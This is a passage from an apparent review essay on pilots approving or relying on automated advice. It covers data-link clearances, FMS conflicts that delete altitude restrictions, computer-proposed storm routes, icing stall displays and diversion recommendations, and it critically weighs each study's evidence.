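All the pilots considered a readback necessary with voice, but they disagreed about whether text and graphics needed one. Most ranked autoloading without a readback highest, though opinions of that procedure varied more than of any other. Every pilot ranked autoloading with a readback first or second. Hahn and Hansman recommended keeping the readback for the time being, but said pilots could read the clearance aloud to each other instead of to the controller.

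That version raises a question their experiment could not address, because only one real pilot flew at a time. Twenty years later, Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis (2013), in *Data Communications Human Factors*, studied it with pairs of airline pilots in a desktop simulator. In each pair, one pilot flew while the other monitored and handled the messages. They tried three procedures for data-linked clearances. In the first, the monitoring pilot read the message aloud and the flying pilot did not read it. In the second, the monitoring pilot read it aloud and the flying pilot then read it silently. In the third, each pilot read it silently in turn.

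Pilots strongly preferred the procedure in which one of them read the message aloud and the other then read it silently. They described this as "trust but verify", but the verifying was unreliable in practice. Pilots departed from the instructions 82 times under this procedure, compared with 24 times when only one pilot read the message and 68 times when both read silently. Usually the flying pilot read along while the other was still speaking, so both had their heads down at the same time. In several cases the flying pilot began carrying out the clearance before reading it, and in six cases apparently never read it. The flying pilot may have seen little point in reading a message they had just heard.

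The check was needed because monitoring pilots misread part of a message aloud six times over the whole experiment. A pilot who relies on hearing the message is misled by any such mistake. When both pilots read the message themselves, they could correct each other. One flying pilot misread two messages silently, and the monitoring pilot corrected him both times when they discussed the clearance.

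Baker and colleagues did not plant errors in the clearances, so their study measured how accurately crews took in a message, not whether they would reject a bad one. They recommended that both pilots read a clearance silently and that one then read it aloud and get the other's agreement, but they had not tested that combination.

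## Thirty Boeing 757 pilots and clearances with hidden conflicts

In both MIT experiments, every fault was in the clearance itself, so a pilot could find it before pressing a key by comparing the clearance with the weather, the charts or the destination. But a sound clearance can also go wrong inside the automation. According to Olson and Sarter, earlier research had not examined whether this difference affects what pilots notice.

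Olson tested this in a simulator for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, with Sarter as committee chair. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents under management by consent, responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. Olson varied how much time the pilots had, whether the data link display used text or graphics, and whether clearances loaded automatically.

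This gave the pilots up to 240 chances to catch a conflict, more than in the two MIT experiments combined. Olson also collected verbal protocols, which are records of what people say about their thinking as they work.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, reported that pilots often couldn't detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure. The pilots therefore approved actions they should have refused, or failed to intervene afterwards. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, concluded that such pilots had not made "informed and accurate decisions" about what the automation proposed. Both works summarize the results by comparing conditions and give no detection rate, so the experiment is better evidence about what makes a conflict hard to notice than about how many pilots would miss one.

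### Conflicts in the clearance and in its execution

Olson and Sarter called a goal conflict inappropriate if the clearance broke a regulation or conflicted with another constraint on the flight, and impossible if it contradicted the aircraft's current state. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expected, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way.

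| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The controller asks for 280 knots below 10,000 feet, where US rules generally allow no more than 250. |
| Impossible goal | The controller tells an aircraft at 10,000 feet to "descend" to 12,000. |
| Automation does less | The pilot approves a descent, but the aircraft stays level because the autopilot is still set to hold the old altitude. |
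| Automation does more | The pilot changes the landing runway, and the FMS also deletes the altitude restrictions. |
| Automation does it differently | The pilot expects an immediate descent, but the FMS waits for the point it has calculated as most economical. |

The "descent" to a higher altitude and the deleted restrictions come from Olson's work, and the other examples are illustrations.

The pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, which they could find before approval only by predicting what the automation would do. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

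In the review for the Air Force, Olson suggests that such actions might surprise pilots because they may be less aware of goals they did not enter themselves. Pilots enter most of the automation's goals, such as a heading or an altitude, but designers build in others, such as staying above a minimum airspeed. People and computers on the ground can add more through data link.

The finding about actions that go beyond expectations rests on very few cases. Eight conflicts across five subtypes would average fewer than two each. If one example were unusually obscure, its whole subtype would look difficult, and testing more pilots on the same eight conflicts would not correct that. The finding is more believable because it has a good explanation, which the runway change illustrates.

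### What happens when the runway changes

Suppose a Boeing 757 is descending toward runway 27 Left. Its flight management system (FMS) holds the route to that runway, including a restriction to cross a point twenty miles from the airport at 7,000 feet. The controller relies on that altitude to keep the aircraft clear of other traffic.

The controller then changes the landing runway to 27 Right, which runs parallel to 27 Left a short distance away. The pilot reads the message and considers whether the aircraft can land there. It can, so the pilot has no reason to object.

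When the pilot enters the new runway, the FMS deletes the altitude restrictions from the stored route. The designers sensibly allowed for the fact that a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, when the old altitudes may be wrong for the new route. But when the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions. The FMS has no information about which of these changes the pilot intends and, as Olson points out, cannot ask, whereas a copilot who was unsure could ask whether the 7,000 feet still applied.

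The pilot approves the change and checks the result. The FMS shows 27 Right, and the route on the map now ends there, as the pilot intended. The pilot doesn't check the altitude restrictions, because moving to a neighboring runway shouldn't affect the altitude at a point twenty miles away.

The FMS now plans a descent without the restriction, and the aircraft might cross the point at 8,500 feet instead of 7,000. This may happen several minutes after the approval, and the pilot may first hear of the problem from the controller. Olson's review cites the dissertation as finding that pilots often don't check for this deletion and so don't detect it.

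The clearance in this example was sound. The pilot considered it and checked that the new runway was in the FMS, so carelessness wasn't the problem, and requiring pilots to read every clearance twice would have made no difference.

### Checking what should change

Olson explained the results with a model in which pilots can detect conflicts in two ways. They can predict what the automation should do and check the indications that would confirm it, or they can notice something on the display without having looked for it, which Olson called data-driven detection. Either could be enough, but both often failed in the experiment. The pilots had trouble forming the right expectations, and the automation gave them poor feedback about its goals and actions.

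This explains why pilots have so much trouble when the automation does more than they expect. If it does less, an indication the pilot is watching fails to change. If it does the task differently, that indication may show the wrong value. But if it does everything the pilot expected and one thing more, all the indications the pilot is watching are correct. The only evidence of a problem is elsewhere, so checking the same indications more carefully won't reveal it.

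The pilot then depends on the display to draw attention to the problem, which the FMS does badly. It stores far more information than it can show at once, a limitation researchers call the keyhole property. To find a deleted restriction, the pilot has to realize that the altitudes need checking, remember where to find them and open that page. According to Olson's review, pilots often overlook relevant information unless something conspicuous, such as a flashing light or a change of color, marks it.

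The review also describes an incident in which an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 cruising off San Francisco. The aircraft slowly lost speed, and the autopilot had to apply more and more control force to keep the wings level. The crew could have found this on their displays, but nothing drew their attention to it, and they would have had to remember the autopilot's limits to know how close it was to reaching them. When they switched the autopilot off, the force needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered.

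In Olson's experiment, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the cluttered FMS page still missed the error. The rest detected it, but some of them had probably opened the page because they already suspected a problem, so making every pilot open it might produce a lower detection rate.

Olson and Sarter based their explanation on what the pilots said as well as what they did. If a pilot talked through a runway change without mentioning altitudes, the pilot probably didn't think about them, which the researchers could not have learned from key presses alone. But people don't say everything they think, and talking through a decision may lead pilots to examine it more carefully than they normally would.

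The explanation leaves open whether pilots didn't know that the FMS deletes altitude restrictions, or knew but didn't think of it at the time. Psychologists call the second problem inert knowledge. According to Olson's review, it is common with automated systems, especially for actions people rarely perform. The review's example is a pilot who was trained to program a holding pattern but can't recall how in flight. Asking pilots after the simulation what happens to the restrictions when the runway changes would help to distinguish the two problems. Pilots who didn't know would need to be told, while the others would need a reminder at the moment of approval.

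### Time pressure, trust and experience

Time pressure made pilots less likely to detect conflicts. Under Olson's model, this may be because a pilot in a hurry has less time to work out what the automation will do and to look through the FMS pages. Olson's review also cites research showing that people under time pressure give more weight to the sources of information they consider most important. For a pilot, these are probably the map and the main flight instruments, which may not show that a restriction is missing.

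The surveyed pilots wanted to move toward management by exception when time is short, and they were right that approval is less reliable then. But management by exception requires a pilot to notice when the automation is doing something unwanted, and the pilots in this experiment often failed to do that even after approving the action themselves. The finding therefore supports giving pilots more time, with little support for letting the automation go ahead without them.

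High trust in air traffic control also contributed to poor detection. For goal conflicts, this is consistent with the MIT pilots' tolerance of odd routes, since a pilot who assumes the controller has good reasons is less likely to look for a mistake.

Low trust in automation also went with poor detection. This is more surprising, because the common worry is that people who trust automation too much will stop checking it. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves. Or perhaps pilots who understand it poorly are surprised by it more often and so come to distrust it. Olson and Sarter did not list trust among the conditions they examined in their 1999 paper, so the pilots probably brought their attitudes with them. If so, the result is a correlation, and it can't show whether changing a pilot's trust would change what the pilot detects.

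Both explanations suggest that warning pilots against trusting the automation isn't enough. A warning may persuade a pilot to look for problems, but the pilot still has to know where to look. The pilot in the runway example could distrust the FMS, check the new runway repeatedly, and still miss the deleted altitude.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely than either newer or more experienced pilots to detect inappropriate behavior by the automated data link system. An airline pilot would typically reach that range within about two years. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough of the automation's peculiarities on the job to make up for it.

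The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Dividing thirty pilots by experience leaves few in each group, so the middle group could easily have done worst by chance. If the pattern is real, pilots are weakest after they stop being beginners, when nobody is watching them especially closely. That is a problem for airlines that rely on pilots to learn about the automation during ordinary flights. Olson notes that training often leaves this to be learned on the job because simulator time is limited and expensive.

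### Autoloading and the "descent" that became a climb

In Olson's experiment, autoloading sent clearances to both the FMS and the mode control panel, where pilots set the altitude, heading and speed that the autopilot will follow. With autoloading, the pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft, so they intervened later when something went wrong.

Olson gives the example of the impossible goal conflict, a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's own. Pilots with autoloading were less likely to notice the conflict. When they missed it and approved the clearance, the aircraft began to climb. Because they did not know their current altitude, they were slow to respond or responded to the wrong problem. Some looked for a fault in the autopilot, although it was following the clearance they had approved.

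Autoloading therefore interfered with detection both before and after approval. Pilots were less likely to compare the new altitude with the current one before they approved the clearance. Afterwards, the climb was an obvious sign of trouble, but they lacked the information to understand it.

In the MIT experiment by Hahn and Hansman, by contrast, pilots with autoloading seemed to catch more of the routing errors. Olson's review may explain the difference. Automation can reduce a pilot's awareness of tactical details, such as the aircraft's current altitude, while leaving more attention for the general route and the hazards along it. Olson cites Hahn and Hansman's work as evidence for the second effect. Whether automation helps overall depends on how much it reduces the pilot's workload and how much it reduces their awareness.

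The two experiments tested different kinds of awareness. To catch the MIT routing errors, pilots had to judge whether a route made sense, for example whether DIALS was a sensible point from which to approach runway 31, whereas they had to know their altitude to catch the impossible descent.

The physical steps of entering a clearance by hand may matter too. If a pilot flying level at 10,000 feet is told to "descend" to 12,000, setting the new altitude on the mode control panel means turning a knob and watching the number go up, which gives the pilot a good chance to notice that the instruction makes no sense. Typing "DIALS" into the FMS takes more effort, but nothing in the letters shows that the point belongs to a different approach. Manual entry may therefore help pilots find an error when the entry itself exposes it, and hinder them when it doesn't.

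The differences between the simulators are consistent with this explanation. In the MIT simulator, autoloading entered the route into the FMS, and pilots could still set altitudes on a copy of the mode control panel. If they usually did so, autoloading spared them the typing, but they still handled the altitude themselves. In Olson's experiment, autoloading took over both the typing and the altitude setting.

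The pilots' experience may also have mattered. Hahn and Hansman's nine pilots averaged 2,583 hours in aircraft with computerized displays, well above the range in which Olson's pilots did worst. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Olson counted hours on one aircraft type and Hahn and Hansman's group could have included some less experienced pilots despite its high average. Still, pilots who know the automation well may have less need for the reminders that manual entry provides.

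Time pressure can't easily explain the difference. Autoloading saves time, so if its main benefit is to let pilots think about the clearance, it should help most when they are in a hurry. Olson varied time pressure and still found that autoloading did harm. Comparing the harm in hurried descents with the harm in the others would show whether the time saved helped the pilots.

The two experiments may also contradict each other less than they seem to, since the benefit of autoloading in the MIT experiment was uncertain. Olson's clearest example of harm comes from one type of conflict. If half of the thirty pilots had autoloading when they met it, that example compares two groups of fifteen.

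A better test would use realistic controls and give pilots both routing errors and impossible altitudes, with and without autoloading. If the explanation is right, autoloading should help pilots catch the routing errors but make them worse at catching the impossible altitudes. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to load long routes automatically but have the pilot set the altitude by hand, which takes only a few seconds.

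### Showing pilots what their approval will change

If pilots miss conflicts because they don't know where to look, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much. Olson recommends that automation show what it will do next and why, as well as what it is doing now. For the runway change, the FMS could list the altitude restrictions it was about to delete and let the pilot keep them, so the pilot would not have to predict the deletion to find it.

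Designers could also make the FMS keep the restrictions when the new runway is parallel to the old one. This would fix a known problem without giving pilots more to read, but it would not prevent surprises that designers had not foreseen. Showing every consequence of an approval would cover more cases. However, a long list of harmless changes would resemble the cluttered page on which pilots missed the error, so the display would have to put the important changes first.

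Olson's review also favors vertical situation displays, which show the planned descent from the side. A deleted restriction could then appear as a change in the shape of the path, which is easier to notice than a missing number. The MIT pilots' success in spotting storms on the map suggests that pictures can work well when they show the problem directly. But graphics alone are not enough. Olson compared text and graphics, yet the dissertation's summary does not list display design among the factors that contributed to poor detection. In an implementation conflict, a picture of the clearance helps little if it leaves out the extra action the automation will take.

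A more ambitious approach is to have the computer look for the conflict. Olson describes an experimental system called the agenda manager, which inferred pilots' goals from what they said and did, then compared those goals with the automation's goals and actions to identify possible misunderstandings. It had been only partly successful when Olson wrote the review. Such a system would also have to avoid too many false alarms, which would give pilots more messages to dismiss.

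Having the second pilot confirm each entry is another possible safeguard, but according to the review it catches relatively few errors because both pilots have a similar understanding of the situation and the automation. If neither expects the FMS to delete an altitude restriction, neither is likely to look for it. Olson therefore wanted procedures to involve people outside the cockpit, such as controllers and dispatchers. In the runway example, the controller could repeat the 7,000-foot restriction along with the new runway, which would give the pilots a reason to check it.

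Olson also argued that procedures should focus on catching errors while pilots are instructing the automation, because people are poor at noticing problems once it has taken over. Approval is therefore a good time for a check, provided the pilot has enough time and can see what will happen.

Olson proposed desktop simulators that pilots could use at work or at home to practice with prepared examples of the automation's limitations. For example, a pilot could change to a parallel runway, watch the altitude restrictions disappear and practice restoring them. Desktop training would cost much less than time in a full simulator, and pilots could repeat it after a year or two on the aircraft, when Olson's results suggest they may need it most.

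## Flight plans suggested by a computer that misjudged the weather

Olson's pilots missed conflicts partly because the FMS made the evidence hard to find. In another experiment, airline pilots could call up the weather, the winds and any route they liked, but some still chose a poor route that a computer had proposed.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested the Flight Planning Testbed, a program that helped pilots change the route of a flight already in the air. The thirty pilots who took part came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the experiment, half of it in training.

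The researchers wanted to know what happens when such a program is brittle, meaning that it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) point out in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that the usual protection is to have a person make the final decision. Management by consent relies on the same protection, which works only if the person can still judge the problem independently after seeing the computer's answer.

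### Three versions of the program

All three versions had a map that showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen listed the fuel, flying time and turbulence for each route, and pilots could compare up to four routes.

In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival times but never proposed a route. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them. In the automatic version, the computer also proposed a route without being asked. As soon as it found a problem with the original route, it displayed one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The instructions said pilots could accept either route or develop their own.

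Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots all thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order.

### Thunderstorms between Cheyenne and San Antonio

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio has been in the air for two minutes, and thunderstorms are scattered along its route. One of them, directly on the flight path, reaches 43,000 feet. The aircraft can't fly higher than 33,000 feet, so the pilot has to go around the storms to the east or to the west.

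The automatic version proposed going east. That route ran between two large, severe storms, though the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along it. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the narrow gap between the storms as clear air.

The researchers took real weather data and picked a case in which the program's normal method produced a poor route, without altering the route themselves. This makes the error more realistic than most planted errors, since a working planning tool could fail in the same way.

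Pilots with the request version got the same eastern route if they asked for no turbulence or rain. If they allowed a little of both, they got a better route to the west.

| Version | Chose the computer's eastern route | Developed more than one kind of route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The second column counts pilots who produced actual flight plans of different kinds, such as one to the east and one to the west.

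Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference and the same five pilots would have gone east anyway, random assignment would still have split them at least this unevenly about three times in ten. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this difference, so the result for this one case is suggestive at best.

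The table also slightly understates how often pilots using the sketching version chose a poor route, because it counts only the computer's route as poor. One of these pilots went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

Only three of the ten pilots who used the request version developed more than one kind of route, yet seven avoided the eastern one. So at least four of those seven developed only one kind. Some of them had probably allowed light turbulence in their request, which gave them the western route straight away. If so, they avoided the error without having to recognize it.

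### Why pilots who checked still chose the poor route

All thirty pilots looked at the weather radar in this case, and those with the automatic version were the most likely to develop more than one kind of route. At least three of the four who accepted the computer's proposal had developed an alternative to it. These findings count against the simplest explanation, that the pilots trusted the computer and didn't check.

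That comparison probably favors the automatic version, because its pilots started with one route on the screen and only had to add another. Even so, a pilot who draws a second route across several states is not approving the computer's route uncritically.

One pilot with the automatic version compared the eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route through Roswell. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of that route, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. After the session, he said he would prefer the western one.

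Several pilots with the automatic version did much the same. According to Layton and colleagues, they rejected the western route because of a single fault, without weighing the two routes as a whole, and then accepted the eastern route because it was the one left. They apparently never considered what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong.

The fault they found in the western route did not necessarily rule it out. A pilot with the request version found moderate turbulence on his own western route, planned to fly that part higher to avoid it, and chose to go west. He had also seen the computer's eastern route first, so seeing the proposal early did not make the mistake inevitable.

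The first case shows more clearly how a ready-made route can change what pilots think about. A line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all thirty pilots went around the north side. Nine of the ten pilots with the request version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took the computer's route. Only two of the ten who sketched chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant.

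Pilots who sketched the route had to build it one leg at a time. Over South Dakota they had to decide whether to turn toward Sioux Falls or continue toward Redwood Falls, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. They could then see that the leg to Sioux Falls passed close to the forecast storm, and some wondered what would happen if the storm moved. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

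Eighteen of the twenty pilots with the other versions looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. They had no reason to zoom in on South Dakota, because the computer had already chosen the route. All ten pilots who sketched routes displayed the airways, the standard routes between navigation points, but half of those with the automatic version never did.

Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The word describes the outcome, but not what the pilots failed to think about or why. A warning against trusting the computer would not have shown these pilots, or Olson's, what to check.

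This explanation seems right to me for the first case, where the researchers could connect a particular decision to a particular view of the map.

It is less well supported for the third, where the three groups did not clearly differ in which displays they opened. The evidence there is mostly what pilots didn't say, but a pilot looking at a finished route may have less to talk about.

One pilot also chose the poor eastern route without any proposal. He sketched his way south from Pueblo, picking each next point by comparing it with its neighbors, and ended up between the two severe storms. He never compared going east with going west, and afterwards he too said that west was clearly better. Drawing the route by hand made him examine each leg closely but kept him from considering the route as a whole.

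The order of the cases may also have contributed. Pilots with the automatic version saw two good proposals before the poor one, which would have given them some reason to trust the computer. Varying the order would have shown whether pilots who saw the poor proposal first were more suspicious of it.

### Where the proposals helped

The second case was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with another line of storms across the route. The storm at the southern end looked smaller, which made going south tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. The southern routes that pilots chose took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel.

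Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the request version. Three of the pilots who sketched had never looked at the winds.

Few of the pilots with the request version looked at the winds either (three of ten), but the computer had taken the winds into account. Their good results therefore didn't show that they were checking the proposals well. An airline that looked only at cases like this one would see better routes and might conclude that the program was working well and that pilots were using it properly.

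The proposals made less difference in the fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. The computer's northern route saved about three minutes and 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly northeast, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of a storm. Seven pilots with the automatic version went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference chance could easily produce. Ten of the thirty went south, and Layton and colleagues regarded both choices as reasonable. Pilots who rejected the northern route had a different attitude to risk, so their choice should not be counted as a false rejection.

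In these three cases, every route pilots chose was acceptable, whichever version they used. The program did harm only when the forecast's uncertainty mattered a great deal. The overall harm from a tool like this depends on how common such situations are, which an experiment with four chosen cases can't measure.

### Dispatchers, and whether it helps to plan first

Airline dispatchers plan flights and monitor them from the ground, and under US rules they share responsibility for a flight's safety with its captain. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith and colleagues later concluded from both groups' results that showing people a recommendation early in their own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

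None of the three versions tested the obvious remedy of holding the proposal back until the person has made a plan. Pilots who sketched their own routes never saw a proposal, and those with the request version could ask for one at any time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a route early from the effect of not having to build one.

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the remedy in military planning. Eighteen members of the US armed forces listed the ways an enemy might position its units, with help from a program that generated such lists. In one scenario, the program's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Some participants saw the program's list first, and others made their own before seeing it.

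Five participants repeated the program's omission, and four of them had made their own lists first. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand, so at least three seem to have given up a better list.

This doesn't show that planning first is harmful. Two of the three procedures began with the person's own list, so about twelve of the eighteen participants would have done so in the flawed scenario, and four out of twelve is not reliably different from one out of six. The average quality of the lists did not fall in that scenario either, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route. But the result counts against assuming that people who think for themselves first will stick to their own conclusions.

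Workload may matter more than the order of events. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), sixteen Federal Aviation Administration volunteers with no experience of the task had four minutes to reroute five flights around storms while handling two other tasks. In some scenarios, the computer never recommended the best route. This did little harm when the other tasks were light, because the volunteers had time to examine the alternatives, but it lowered their scores when those tasks were heavy. Volunteers who had learned when the recommendations were reliable did better under high workload.

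In that experiment, a route's score depended on four numbers that the volunteers could display, so anyone with enough time could find a better route. The pilots flying to San Antonio needed to consider something the computer had left out, and some didn't, even with about an hour and a half for four cases. More time helps people who know what to check but may do little for others.

Airlines have since put route proposals into regular use. Aerospace America reported that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from a program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The program can send a suggestion while a dispatcher is planning a route. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the dispatchers turned down the right suggestions.

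### Choosing a route and approving one

Pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed experiment chose among routes, and could draw as many as they liked, instead of only approving or rejecting a single one. The proportion who took the poor route with the automatic version, four in ten, therefore can't be compared with the misses in the clearance experiments or used to estimate how often people would approve a bad route under management by consent.

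Pilots who can only accept or reject a proposal could well do worse. The original route leads into a storm that the aircraft can't climb over, so a pilot who rejects the eastern route still has to find another, which is the hardest part of the problem. Even pilots who had the tools to build an alternative accepted the eastern route once they had found a fault in the western one. Pilots without those tools would have even more reason to accept it.

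But a pilot asked only whether the eastern route is safe has a narrower question to answer. Several pilots in the experiment compared the routes for turbulence and never considered whether the gap between the storms might close. A request for approval could raise that possibility directly, for example by showing where the storms would be if they moved farther than forecast. Layton and colleagues did not test anything like this.

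Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to examine both to choose. The pilots' federations have similarly demanded options instead of a fixed outcome. Showing both routes might help, but several pilots who accepted the eastern route had already compared it with a western one. The researchers also warned that people may fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one.

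They also suggested warning the pilot when a proposed route passes too close to a developing storm, or not displaying such a route. That would fix the San Antonio case, but not the weaknesses that designers don't know about. A different approach is to give people information without recommending anything, as the sketching version did. Researchers have tested this approach with pilots flying into icing conditions.

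## Wrong advice on icing and diversions

The pilots who rerouted flights around storms had time to compare several options. A pilot whose iced aircraft starts to stall has very little time, and ice can cause two kinds of stall that need opposite responses. An aid that identifies the wrong kind can easily leave the pilot worse off than having no aid.

### Two stalls with opposite remedies

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Ice on the wing makes this happen sooner than the pilot expects. To recover, the pilot pushes the control column forward, which lowers the nose.

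Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. According to AOPA's *Wx Watch Tailplane Icing*, the tailplane normally produces a downward force, so when it stalls, the tail rises abruptly and the nose drops. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* recommends pulling back on the controls, retracting the flaps and maintaining or reducing thrust. Flaps are panels that extend from the wing for landing. Tail stalls usually happen when the flaps are fully extended, so retracting them reverses the change that probably caused the stall.

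A pilot who mistakes a tail stall for a wing stall, or the reverse, makes the stall worse. Pushing forward in a tail stall steepens the dive, and pulling back in a wing stall keeps the wing at too steep an angle. Tail stalls usually occur on approach, when the aircraft may be too low for a second recovery attempt.

Pilots tend to favor the wing-stall remedy out of habit, because they practice it in training. Very few aircraft are susceptible to tail stalls, according to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*, so most pilots have probably never needed the tail-stall remedy. A tail stall can shake the control column, while a wing stall can shake the whole airframe, but the pilot has to interpret these clues quickly. Looking for the ice may not help either. In a survey that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) reported in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing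 Safety*, 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on visual checks to detect ice, but pilots can't always see the tailplane, particularly at night.

### Showing pilots the problem or the remedy

Bragg's group was developing a system to infer from an aircraft's behavior how ice was affecting it. The system could present the result to the pilot on a status display or a command display. A status display shows what is wrong, such as ice on the tailplane, and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display shows what to do, such as pull back, so the pilot doesn't have to work out the response from a diagnosis.

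*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two displays using 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of a real icing encounter. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

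Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, published the stall rates for the two displays combined.

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Wrong information raised the stall rate by 59 percentage points, while correct information lowered it by 12. At those rates, the aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time, or about five times for every time it was wrong, for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it. If it were right 70 percent of the time, pilots would stall about 39 percent of the time.

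That calculation assumes pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way. They might well trust it more and do worse when it was wrong, in which case 83 percent would not be enough.

The pilots who received wrong information stalled three times as often as the pilots without an aid, though both groups could feel the same shaking. The misinformed pilots probably had enough evidence, but they seem to have relied on the display instead of evidence they would otherwise have used.

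Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information hurt performance most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Command displays probably did more harm because a pilot told to pull back can do so without thinking about the tailplane, while a pilot with a status display still has to think about which surface has ice and what to do about it, and may notice that the shaking doesn't fit the diagnosis. Wrong status displays also did harm, perhaps because pilots mostly choose the response to a diagnosis by recalling a rule, so a pilot who believes a wrong diagnosis will usually do the wrong thing.

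Neither display involved management by consent in the strict sense, because the pilots flew the recovery by hand. Many pilots seem to have followed wrong commands even though doing so took more effort than pressing an approval key.

Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues were more favorable to command displays. They suggested using them when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall. They suggested status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. A stall on approach is both urgent and severe, so this advice supports both displays in the situation the experiment tested. The choice then depends on how much time a command saves and how often it is wrong. With stall rates like these, a command display would be justified only if the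 aid were much more reliable than the one in the simulator.

### Choosing another airport

When a flight can't land at its destination, the pilots must divert to another airport. They usually have longer to decide than in a stall, but they have to weigh runways, weather, fuel, medical care and what the airline wants. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of a diversion aid with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. Each pilot flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone and used only one version of the aid, on a tablet.

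All four versions had a map and a table of nearby airports. The baseline version showed them only once an emergency had begun, with no other support. The recommendation version ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. The continuous version also showed the table during normal flight so pilots could prepare. It highlighted possible problems in yellow or red but made no recommendations. The fourth version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand.

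In the scenario with poor advice, a flight from Sharm El Sheikh was about an hour from Hamburg when a power outage closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything not shown in the table.

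The researchers told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of capacity, so the pilots who still chose Hanover were those who had never considered traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between the baseline and the recommendation version, one pilot against six, is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues calculated a 2 percent probability of chance producing a difference at least this large, but they tested only whether the aid made things worse. Testing for a difference in either direction gives about 4 percent.

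The evidence in the second column is weaker. Two of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, and didn't mention traffic. Five baseline pilots thought of the traffic, compared with two of those who saw recommendations, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the recommendation version changed where pilots went, but it is less certain that it stopped them from thinking about traffic.

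Individual pilots' behavior suggests that it may have. Of the eight pilots with recommendations, five considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The other three ignored the recommendations and generated their own options, and two of them thought of the traffic. But nobody assigned those three to think independently, so they may have been more thorough people to begin with.

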